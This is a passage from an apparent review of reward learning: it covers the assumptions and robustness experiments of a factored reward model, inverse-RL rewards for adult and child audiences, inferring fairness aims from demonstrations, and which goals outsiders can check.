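- The learned representation has the same distribution in every condition and is sufficient to predict the judgement, while z_c contains nothing superfluous.
- Any set of texts whose definition depends on z_n is more common in one condition than in another.

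The second assumption rules out raters with different aims, so the theorem presupposes a shared objective and can't be evidence for one. The assumption also rules out differences in the kinds of cases each group rates. If one group of users asks harder questions and receives less accurate answers, the causal part of the data has changed.

The last requirement is stricter than it looks. Suppose 30% of answers are short, 50% medium and 20% long in one condition, and the shares are 20%, 50% and 30% in another. Medium answers are equally common in both, so a representation could record whether an answer is medium-length and still have the same distribution in each condition, provided that length is unrelated to quality. More conditions would not necessarily prevent this. If length varies continuously, Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that, for any finite number of conditions, some set of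 lengths is equally common in all of them, so the requirement fails. The training procedure penalises the spurious part for helping to predict the raters' choices and doesn't compare conditions, so only experiments can show whether the method works in practice.

Those experiments are encouraging. In one, the researchers added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. On similarly altered test data, an ordinary reward model trained on these examples was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on unaltered data. For the factored model, the difference was 1.7 points. In another test, the researchers replaced the correct final answer to a maths problem with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution alone. The factored model gave the altered solution a lower score in 86.1% of cases, and the ordinary model did so in 65.0%. Editing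 a text this way is an intervention on one feature, which is much harder to do by replacing one surgeon with another.

### Separate rewards for separate audiences

If readers want different things from the answers, a developer can learn a separate reward for each audience. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) does this for adults and children. Unlike most work on reward models, it learns the rewards from demonstrations. It describes each answer by eight measures, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. For each audience, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the language model's own answers. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. A single language model then trains on both rewards and adapts its answer to the stated audience.

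The table shows how often another AI model preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model, leaving out ties.

| Training | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 71.9% | 85.8% |
| Copying, then the learned rewards | 80.1% | 91.5% |
| Copying, then the average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 68.6% | 79.0% |

The learned rewards helped both audiences, while the simple average made the answers worse than copying alone. The average was the same for both audiences, but it also ignores topic and length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separate rewards.

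GPT-5.1 alone wrote the demonstrations in this experiment, for two different audiences. One could also describe the two rewards as a single objective, to suit the reader, with the audience as part of the situation. Similarly, a doctor who respects different patients' wishes could be described as having one objective. Apparently different objectives may become one when the recording includes the variable that distinguishes them, such as the audience or the patient's wishes. This doesn't work for every difference, because a reward that takes the expert's name as an input would make any set of experts "share" an objective.

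### Fairness aims behind decisions

Disagreements about fairness are harder to explain this way. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer how a decision-maker weighs accuracy against several measures of fairness. Demographic parity compares the shares of two groups that receive a favourable decision, and equal opportunity compares those shares among qualified people only.

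Suppose two admissions boards both value accuracy and can tell who is qualified, but one also wants demographic parity and the other wants equal opportunity. Each group has 100 applicants, and there are as many places as qualified applicants.

| Region | Qualified, groups A and B | Admitted by the parity board | Admitted by the opportunity board |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
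| Second | 60 and 30 | 45 and 45 | 60 and 30 |

In the first region the boards make identical decisions, so no number of records would reveal their different aims. In the second, which differs only in its mix of applicants, the parity board rejects 15 qualified applicants from group A and admits 15 unqualified ones from group B. A new mix can reveal a fairness aim because the aim depends on the decisions for a whole group, so changing the mix can change which decisions are best. A new case mix doesn't resolve the shaping ambiguity for surgeons, because the reward for each action depends only on the patient's situation.

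The method of Blandin and Kash repeatedly trains a classifier using its current guess at the weights, then adjusts the weights to favour whatever still distinguishes the expert's results from the learner's. Usually the expert has information that the learner lacks, as in the highway example, where only the expert heard the horn. Here the learner has the extra information, because its data include the true outcome, which the expert didn't know. An algorithm that used this outcome could make perfect decisions and would treat the expert's honest mistakes as deliberate. Blandin and Kash therefore require the learner to make the same decision for people with the same recorded characteristics, whatever their outcomes.

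Blandin and Kash tested the method on four algorithms, each with a known fairness aim. For the two designed for demographic parity and equal opportunity, the weights for those aims stood out. They also used weights learned from Massachusetts income data to train classifiers for Mississippi. These classifiers mostly came closer to the original algorithms, retrained on Mississippi data, than a direct copy of the Massachusetts decisions did. The results show that fairness aims can carry over to a new population, but not whether human decision-makers share such aims. Blandin and Kash also warn that the method may learn an expert's bias.

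### Checkable and disputed goals

The fields differ in how much of the goal an outsider can check without asking the experts what they wanted.

| Field | What a researcher can check | What experts may still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks | Whether the object reached its place | Speed, care and wear on the robot |
| Maths answers | Whether the final answer is correct | Clarity and length |
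| Driving | Collisions and travel time | How much time a larger safety margin is worth |
| Surgery | Complications, deaths and duration | How to weigh those outcomes against one another |
| Conversation with an AI | Some factual claims | Whom the answer should suit and what counts as harm |
| Admissions | Decision rates and some later outcomes | Which measure of fairness matters |

When researchers can check whether a goal was met, they can measure skill separately from the objective. If one operator drops the can more often than another under the same time limit, they can attribute this to lower skill without assuming a different objective. In driving and surgery, most experts want to avoid the same bad outcomes, so they more plausibly disagree about how much to give up to avoid them. A test of skill could not resolve the difference between the two admissions boards, because each may be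 carrying out its own aim perfectly.

Results from reward models are rough evidence of the same contrast. On unfamiliar test sets, the factored model picked the better answer in 85.6% of maths pairs, where one solution was right and the other wrong, but in only 62.3% of general dialogue pairs. Disagreement about the goal could explain part of the difference, although the dialogue pairs may also have been harder to judge. Having several people rate each dialogue pair, first by one stated standard and then by their own, would help separate the two explanations.
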